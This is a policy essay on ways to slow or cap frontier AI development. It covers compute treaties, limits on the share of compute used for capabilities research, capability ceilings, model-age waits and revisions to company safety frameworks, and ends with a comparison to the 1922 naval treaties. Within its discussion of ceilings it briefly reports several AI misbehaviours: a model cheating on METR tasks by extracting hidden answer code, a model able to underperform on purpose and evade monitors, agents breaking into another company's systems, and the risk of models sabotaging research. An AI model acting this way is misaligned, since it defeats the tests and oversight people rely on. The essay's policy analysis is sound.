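The most obvious objection to such a treaty is that it is unlikely, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist. They suggest starting with joint declarations and information exchanges between the United States and China, then advance notice of large training runs, and finally limits. Barnett argues that governments should at least keep the option open, partly because chips will be harder to find once they have spread more widely. Waiting also risks the creation of a dangerous model, which might take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. No country could prove that it had deleted every copy.

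That is a good reason to prepare early, but a weaker reason to impose the ceiling early. A ban now might be timely if dangerous models are two years away, but if they are thirty years away, governments would have to maintain inspections and research limits for three decades before the treaty prevented anything.

The losses would be large in either case. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the United States' technological lead. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more, assuming that someone builds AI able to outperform people at every task. So a large minority of the field accepts something like MIRI's premise. Even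 someone who accepts it might prefer a milder measure, such as a limit on the share of a company's computing that goes into improving its models.

Critics also fear the power that the treaty would give to governments, which would track chips, inspect private data centres and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. The comparison with nuclear power is fair for data centres, which are large, expensive and few, but it is less reassuring if the ceiling has to keep falling. Barnett warns that efficiency gains could eventually make dangerous training possible on a single consumer graphics chip. Governments would then have to inspect homes to enforce the treaty, which Scher and colleagues don't think would be morally acceptable.

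## Limits on the share of compute used to improve models

A company can keep every training run below a compute cap and still devote most of its chips to making AI more capable. It can run thousands of small experiments, generate training data and use existing models to search for better algorithms. In 2026 several groups proposed limiting all of this work to a share of a company's total compute. Companies could still run and sell the models they already had.

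The proposals followed two appeals to slow down, or "pace", AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to do this. The letter's central request contains no number. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that companies might coordinate limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The firm's summary includes no figures for these limits.

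### Minimums for customers and safety research

The first figures came in August, in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The paper's simplest option, which the group sees as a stopgap, is to make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. This amounts to a pause, because any chip not serving customers would have to stand idle. Compliance is fairly easy to check, but companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

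A longer-lasting option sets two minimums, for example 70 per cent of computing for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5 per cent for improving capabilities. The group expects some safety research to improve capabilities too, and when it modelled the policy, it assumed this would be worth another 5 per cent of computing, for an effective total of 10 per cent.

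The customer minimum also needs a definition of a customer. Suppose Brightwell pays to use Larkmoor's model, has it write and grade millions of programming exercises, and sells the results back to Larkmoor as training data. Larkmoor's records show a sale to an outside customer, but the compute was used to improve its next model. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

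### How a company would count its computing

In November, two members of the group published a proposal to limit capabilities research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) starts with a log of every job that a company's chips run. For a research job, the log records the owner, the code, the datasets, the chip-hours and any further jobs or AI agents that it started. For a customer's job, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the results feed into training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

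The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion rate can determine whether the company complies. Suppose Larkmoor uses 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for capabilities research and 800,000 H100s for everything else, all running constantly. By peak speed, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, so the research uses 22 per cent of the total. If Larkmoor counts each B200 as two H100s, the share is exactly 20 per cent. Either rate might be defensible, because a chip's relative speed depends on the job. Dean and Larsen would at least require companies to publish the rates they use.

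Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Capabilities work includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and using models internally for any of these purposes. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.

The company then publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that an independent auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The auditor verifies the disclosure.

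Dean and Larsen give two illustrative disclosures, one without a limit and one with capabilities work held to 20 per cent.

| Use of computing | No limit | 20 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
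| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1 per cent in the second column is inferred from their total of 20. In this example, the company more than doubles the computing it uses for safeguards and other non-capabilities research, but most of the computing it takes from capabilities goes to paying customers.

Auditing such a disclosure seems feasible in principle. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. According to Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), auditors would have to establish both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others. The second task is like searching for hidden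 chips under a treaty, but a company has fewer ways to hide them than a state does. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with employee-level access, backed by government enforcement, would be enough within one country.

### A share of what?

A percentage cap doesn't limit the absolute amount of research. Cutting capabilities work from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing reduces it by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total computing doubled every year, its capabilities research could return to the old level after about 21 months without exceeding the cap. The company would still do less of this research than it would without the cap, but a regulator that wanted to hold research at a fixed level would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

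The share also depends on whose chips are counted. Suppose Larkmoor has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and uses 60 per cent of them for capabilities research. Castellan, the conglomerate in the earlier example, has another 300,000 that serve cloud customers. If Castellan buys Larkmoor and the rule counts the whole group, the share falls to 60,000 out of 400,000, or 15 per cent. Larkmoor would go from three times the limit to comfortably below it without reducing its capabilities research. Counting only the developer's own chips would prevent this, but regulators would then have to decide which chips belong to a developer that rents most of its computing from its owner.

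Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent AI from taking control from humans, and want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

The timing of that extra year is also a weakness. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant percentage limit gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI could help more with safety research. The think tank IFP instead proposes a trigger that would give companies incentives to move computing and staff out of automated AI research only once that research crossed a threshold for severe risk. This would avoid giving up useful progress too early,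 but someone would have to recognise the threshold in time. Lifland argues for acting sooner, partly because algorithms improve even while large training runs wait for approval, so a company could make a sudden leap once it got permission to train.

### One experiment, two purposes

Any such limit depends on classifying work correctly, and much of it is hard to classify. Suppose Larkmoor trains a model to find mistakes in another model's programs because its safety team wants to catch deliberate sabotage. The same checker can grade programs during reinforcement learning, which teaches the next model to write better code. An accurate log of the code, data and chip-hours won't show whether training the checker was safety research or work to improve models.

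Small errors in sorting can matter a great deal. If Larkmoor reports 20 per cent of its computing as capabilities work and mislabels another 5 per cent as safety work, it is really using 25 per cent:

25 ÷ 20 = 1.25

Larkmoor does a quarter more capabilities research than the rule allows. The excess is the mislabelled share divided by the permitted share, so a company that mislabelled the same 5 per cent would exceed a 10 per cent limit by half. Under the August minimums, which leave 5 per cent for capabilities, it would do twice the permitted amount. A stricter limit therefore requires more accurate classification, and also gives a company more reason to dispute how its research is classified.

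Using 25 per cent of compute for research instead of 20 would probably speed up progress by less than a quarter, because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute used. If progress depends roughly on the logarithm of research compute, the increase would undo about a fifth of the slowdown from the original cut. That loss is tolerable as long as the mislabelling doesn't grow.

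Dean and Larsen claim that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They don't specify in their summary what the 6 per cent is a share of. If it is a share of all computing, a company reporting 20 per cent could be using 26. That would be 30 per cent more than the limit allows, and a larger error than Larkmoor's. If it is a share of the reported capabilities work, the true figure would be at most 21.2 per cent.

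### Defining, publishing, sampling and punishing

A regulator could count every doubtful case as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work outside it, but that is hard to ensure. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to include some harmless work rather than miss work that speeds up AI. They say the simplest robust definition would cover everything an AI company does, but propose a narrower one so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and outsiders still have access to the models. If the boundary proves too difficult to apply, they would consider also limiting narrow safety research or narrow product development.

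The drawback of a broad definition is that useful safety work has to compete for the same 20 per cent. If Larkmoor's checker counts as capabilities work, the compute it uses comes out of the share available for training a better product. Managers under commercial pressure might well cancel the checker first.

In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project tries to avoid classifying research by requiring companies to publish it. Auditors would check that a company had published the code and results of its safety research, instead of judging what the research was for. A company that used the compute set aside for safety to do capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. It would therefore have less reason to do so, though a published discovery could still speed up the whole industry. The publication rule also discourages companies from testing safety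 methods on their best private code, where tests would often be most useful. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and start with a minimum of only 5 per cent. It would raise this to perhaps 25 per cent if the research seemed to improve safety much more than capabilities.

Random sampling works well against large-scale mislabelling. In the second disclosure above, non-capabilities research takes up 11 per cent of computing. If 5 of those 11 percentage points were really capabilities work, about 14 of the 30 sampled projects would be mislabelled on average. A single project using 0.1 per cent of the company's computing would have about a 24 per cent chance of appearing in one report, but a 97 per cent chance of appearing at least once in six months of fortnightly reports. Even then, it might not be recognised as mislabelled. Larkmoor could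 truthfully describe its checker as a tool for detecting sabotage, and readers may still disagree about the label.

Legal liability would give executives a reason to settle such doubts honestly. Dean and Larsen suggest first reporting the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large developers. But SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a company that spends tens of millions on one training run. The two want to move the figures quickly into financial disclosures, or another channel where false statements carry serious penalties. They expect that directors would then order internal checks. Liability works best against plain lies, such as leaving a data centre out of the log, and less well against a debatable classification that the company's researchers sincerely believe.

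### Agreements between competitors

A company could adopt a limit alone, but it would risk losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues that for this reason no company wants to slow down first, even if they would all prefer a slower race. They could promise to slow down together, but American antitrust law may forbid it.

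The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification would probably not save a pacing agreement in this category. Under the more lenient "rule of reason", a court would weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. The agreement's wording and structure could affect which test applies. A promise to slow development collectively looks worse than a joint safety programme in which each company sets its own timetable.

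A limit on research shares doesn't fit clearly into either category. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company serves far more customers than before, so its current output rises. But it develops new products more slowly, and a court could treat product development as the output the companies had agreed to restrict. Existing antitrust exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. His proposed first step, independent evaluators inside each company, doesn't require an agreement between competitors, and Anthropic committed to it on its own.

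If the government imposed the limit, companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that the government could already require pacing with little preparation. A reader commented on the post that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, so an agency would have trouble finding the authority to require pacing. A new statute would also be hard to pass. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an AI bill might get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but President Trump opposes pacing, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House.

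### Falling behind China

Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. By that estimate, a one-year delay could eliminate that lead. Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit covering both countries might be impossible to achieve.

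The main reply is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't do these things. It concludes that limits on computing would cost the United States part of its lead, but probably not all. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so faster American progress might give China better models to steal.

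80,000 Hours estimates that the United States also has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so a fifth of the American total would still be more than three times China's. This comparison somewhat overstates the American advantage, because the American chips are split among several competing companies that duplicate one another's work. The estimates of how much China relies on the United States are also uncertain, and many of the people making these arguments already favour a slowdown.

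The AI Futures Project would have the United States speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This makes a national limit less risky to try, but it also restricts how long the limit can last. The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American development stopped completely, and it expects a slowdown in the United States alone to gain at most a year or so.

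## Limits on what released and internal models can do

A cap on capability limits what a model can do or who may use its abilities. It addresses the danger more directly than a limit on research, which can slow a company down but may still leave it with a dangerous model. The leading AI companies have written most of these caps themselves, in documents called safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the precautions the company promises to take if a model has them. The listed abilities mostly serve to trigger precautions, and a company can still sell a model that has one of them if it considers its precautions good enough.

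### Thresholds mostly without numbers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions for the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a model reaches that level by meeting either one. The first is the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The second is the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a score, so OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many".

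OpenAI did use scores as evidence when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did well and also exploited two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole, which is sensible because a perfect score on known flaws doesn't prove that a model can find new ones. But this also means that outsiders can't check the decision against a published figure.

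Anthropic also put its thresholds into words. In 2025 its policy required stronger security for a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Its threshold for AI research, though, is now close to a number, since it is the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development.

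In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it hadn't reached that point. It invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to check. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, a range that includes Anthropic's threshold.

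The result also depends on what Anthropic counts. Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. If Anthropic made exactly two years of progress in one, and AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the extra year, AI alone would have produced a speed-up of 1.8, just below the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

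Few people can check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to verify. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but they would apply to almost any company whose research was speeding up, and outsiders most need the evidence when that happens.

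### One model, several levels of access

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It confirmed them on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. In the meantime it had delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its protections, which it then judged sufficient.

Astra's limits depend on the user. It refuses advanced cybersecurity requests from ordinary customers, and it also refuses some requests that could have legitimate uses when they come from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI lets a small group of approved testers use the same model's advanced abilities, and it planned to extend that access, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend computer systems.

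Refusals do not stop every attempt at misuse. In OpenAI's tests of deliberate attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect misuse. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic made a similar distinction more visible in June 2026, when it released one model under two names with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. In the system card, a safety report covering both, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If a rule capped the capabilities of "released models", officials would have to decide whether to test Fable, Mythos or the underlying model.

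Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators, rather than companies, assign such tiers. Regulators would rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would decide the tier. Larkmoor couldn't make a frontier model available to everyone by calling it a school tutor, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands." This prevents the simplest kind of relabelling, but someone still has to measure the capability.

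Tiers also depend on the company keeping the model on its own computers. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They could do this because Meta had published the model's parameters. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them or withdraw their access.

Restrictions on customers don't limit what a company does with its own models. OpenAI's framework also covers internal development, and the company paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Delaying public release limits internal work much less. ChinaTalk points out that a delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, although Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for new models to learn from.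 So if American companies held back each model for six more months, the gap between the two countries might change little.

### A 24-hour ceiling

A country could instead set a numerical ceiling by banning any model with a "50 per cent time horizon" above 24 hours. This measure, which METR developed, is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a 24-hour horizon might finish a 24-hour task in much less than a day.

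In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated results with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes.

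The table applies the hypothetical ceiling to METR's figures. "Prove" means that the whole 95 per cent interval must be on the relevant side of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Best estimate decides | Developer must prove it is below | Regulator must prove it is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
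| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Banned | Banned | Unclear |

If the law goes by the best estimate, whether Sol is legal depends on how officials score cheating. Under either standard of proof, discarding the cheating and counting it as failure lead to the same result, because both intervals include 24 hours. The result then depends on who has to prove the case. A legislature that set a 24-hour limit without specifying how to score cheating or who has to prove the case would leave the main decision to whoever ran the test.

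Under a ceiling, METR's usual scoring would also give the developer of a model near the limit less reason to stop it cheating, because a model that cheats on hard tasks scores lower than one that solves them honestly. Counting cheating as success would fix this but could get a model banned for abilities it doesn't have. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models.

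A model's performance also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, tested Astra in two set-ups and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, and Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent.

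Under a 50 per cent ceiling on scores, Astra would be legal at three of its six reasoning settings in the Standard set-up and at none of them with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning didn't always raise Astra's score. In the Standard set-up, it scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning turned off and 17.5 per cent on the low setting.

ARC Prize publishes both sets of results because the Standard set-up gives a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what a customer can get from the model. A ceiling meant to prevent harm should probably use the strongest set-up available to users, but that set-up changes after release. A month after METR's evaluation of Sol, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the company had raised the same model's results without retraining it. A model could therefore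 be under the ceiling at release and over it a few weeks later.

Officials couldn't safely leave the testing to developers. Companies usually want high scores, but a company facing a ceiling would want a score just below it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. There was no sign that OpenAI wanted a low score, but this ability would make a ceiling harder to enforce.

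### Waiting until a model is nine months old

The AI Futures Project suggests a limit that avoids these tests. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They could still offer newer models to customers. This limit on age also indirectly limits capability, because older models are usually weaker.

Making each model wait before it contributes to the next is meant to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. With a nine-month wait, the loop can repeat only about four times in three years. The wait also delays the point at which a model doing research is capable enough to sabotage that research, or to train a successor to serve the current model's goals.

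Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's voluntary steps and proposes principles for legislation. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

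Suppose Larkmoor finishes a new model on the first day of January, April, July and October 2027. On 1 October, a nine-month rule would let its researchers use the January model. A 90-day rule would let them use the July model, and a 14-day rule would let them switch to the October model on 15 October. A 14-day wait gives staff some time to study a new model, but it hardly slows a company that takes months to train each one.

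Dates are easier to check than abilities, provided everyone agrees when training ended. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post doubted that they would. If Larkmoor gives its January model another round of reinforcement learning in September, the regulator could treat it as nine months old or as new. If every update resets the model's age, Larkmoor can't fix a fault in it without losing it for research until the following summer. But Larkmoor could keep rebuilding the January model and call it old if updates never reset its age. The regulator could reset the age only after large updates, but it would then need a threshold for "large", probably in FLOP.

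Larkmoor could also sell its newest model to Brightwell, which would use it for AI research and sell the results back, so the age limit would have to apply to the model's customers too. An exemption for safety work would bring back the problem of research that serves two purposes, like Larkmoor's sabotage checker.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected to the power that Amodei's plan would give officials. He thought Amodei had explained how to control AI but not how to control the regulator. He also thought rules for frontier companies would favour the existing ones, which can afford the lawyers. His first objection applies most to the power to extend the waiting period, which an agency could use to turn a 90-day delay into an indefinite ban.

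In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer to cap risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the law might require it to stay below a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. That sounds stricter than it is. A company exactly at the limit for a year would create a total risk of:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11.4 per cent

The group concedes that such estimates are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. But a company could earn permission to advance by making its models safer, which an age limit doesn't allow.

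### When a company changes its own limit

Anthropic has rewritten its commitments more than once. In 2023 it promised to define each safety level before its models reached the one below. When it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level in May 2025, it had published general capability thresholds for the fourth, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

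Anthropic made a larger policy change in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its rivals pressed ahead. If Anthropic stopped, less careful companies might take its place at the frontier.

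That argument has some force, but if every company waits for a significant lead before pausing, as the new condition allows, most will never have to pause. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic has still slowed down by choice. In November it delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close the race is. These decisions show that a company that drops a pledge won't necessarily stop holding back, though customers and governments now have to rely more on the judgement of Anthropic's managers. California's SB 53 helps only a little, because it requires large developers to follow their frameworks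 but lets them revise those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons.

In February 2026, the month it dropped the pledge to pause, Anthropic refused to change its limits on how the US defence department could use Claude. It had supplied the department with its models but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Defence officials replied that they had no plans for either, and that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do.

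The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in March. The government argued in court that a supplier opposed to a mission might alter or disable its model during an operation. Anthropic answered that it could not do this once the model was running on the military's systems.

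On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered the case.

Anthropic accepted the loss of government work to keep its restrictions, but those restrictions applied only to its own models. Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified systems. OpenAI said its agreement also excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. Legislation wouldn't necessarily impose such restrictions either, since even the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

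## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their navies by weight. Its numbers were ceilings, unlike most AI thresholds now in law, and they stayed in force until the end of 1936. Meanwhile, navies found several ways to get more fighting power under the same numbers. The treaty permitted some of these methods, and others plainly broke it.

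### What the Washington Treaty limited

The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns. For new ships, the term covered any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that weighed more than 10,000 tons or had a gun with a bore above 8 inches. The figures in the two tables come from HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

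| Limit on total tonnage | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

| Type of ship | Largest ship allowed | Largest gun allowed | Limit on total tonnage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | Yes |
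| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 8 inches | Yes |
| Other warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | No |

The capital ship totals would apply only after new ships had replaced the old ones. Until then, each country could keep the ships the treaty named. Britain therefore started above its total, with 580,450 tons, and the United States started below its own, with 500,650. Replacement would be slow because a ship generally had to be 20 years old before it could be replaced. No country could start building a new capital ship until November 1931, except for two British ships and a few French and Italian ones.

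The treaty also blocked some changes in a ship's ownership or use. Members couldn't sell or give a warship to another navy, or build oversized warships for countries outside the treaty. In peacetime they couldn't prepare merchant ships to carry guns, except by strengthening the decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

### Weight without fuel

These tonnages are in "standard displacement", which the treaty defined as the weight of a ship with its crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. As Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, points out, no ship was ever in this condition.

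Leaving fuel out of the limit was a compromise between countries with different needs. An American ship had to carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific, while an Italian one could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour to make room for it. They still needed a larger hull to hold the fuel, so the rule reduced their disadvantage but did not remove it.

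The uncounted weight added 28 per cent to the American battleship *Washington*, begun in 1938. Its standard displacement was 35,000 tons, but it weighed 44,800 tons fully loaded. The limits thus restrained a ship's guns and armour much more than its range. The EU's compute threshold similarly omits the computation a model uses to answer questions.

The definition also left some room for judgement because it counted the ammunition and stores that a ship was "intended" to carry in war, and each navy knew better than anyone else what it intended its ships to carry. Governments sent one another the dimensions and tonnage of each new capital ship and carrier, but the treaty didn't provide for inspectors to weigh ships or check their stores.

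### Battlecruisers that became carriers

When the treaty was signed, the United States was building six *Lexington*-class battlecruisers, fast ships with heavy guns and moderate armour. The treaty listed all six for scrapping, but Article IX let each country convert two ships it would otherwise have to scrap into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The US Navy chose the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which were the closest to completion. It estimated that each conversion would cost $22.4 million, not counting the $6.7 million already spent on each hull, compared with $27.1 million for a new carrier.

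Even 33,000 tons was not enough. The navy expected each converted ship to weigh nearly 36,000 tons, and fitting engines of half the power would have made it about 7 knots slower. Instead the navy relied on another clause, which let members add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they reconstructed a ship they had kept:

33,000 + 3,000 = 36,000 tons

The clause seems to have been meant for modernising older ships, but the Americans applied it to ships they hadn't finished. No other signatory challenged this.

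A 1922 navy drawing reproduced by Shipscribe lists the planned carrier's normal displacement as 38,830 tons and its displacement under the treaty's definition as 33,000. According to FAS, the two ships used 66,000 tons of the American carrier allowance, leaving 69,000. In 1927 the navy's General Board, which advised on shipbuilding, proposed using all of the remainder by building one 13,800-ton carrier in each of the next five years. If the extra 3,000 tons per ship had counted, only 63,000 tons would have been left.

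This change of category was open and mostly lawful, and the ships remained subject to a ceiling, though a different one. The change mattered more than the tonnage suggests. The treaty described the carriers of 1921 as "experimental", and nobody could be sure how useful they would become. The two converted ships, each designed for 78 aircraft, gave the US Navy years of practice in carrier tactics before the Second World War. The limit on capital ships, the main naval weapon in 1922, therefore helped to develop the carrier, which had become one of the main weapons by 1942.

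### Cruisers at 10,000 tons

Cruisers were smaller and faster than battleships, and the treaty limited the size of each one but not how many a country could build. Navies soon began building cruisers close to the 10,000-ton limit, with 8-inch guns. Nvidia later designed its chips to the limit in the same way. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes the resulting competition in these "treaty cruisers" and in submarines, which the treaty didn't limit at all. France and Japan in particular used both to make up for having fewer battleships. The limit may even have made cruisers larger, since a navy that built a smaller one risked facing an opponent's cruiser of the maximum size.

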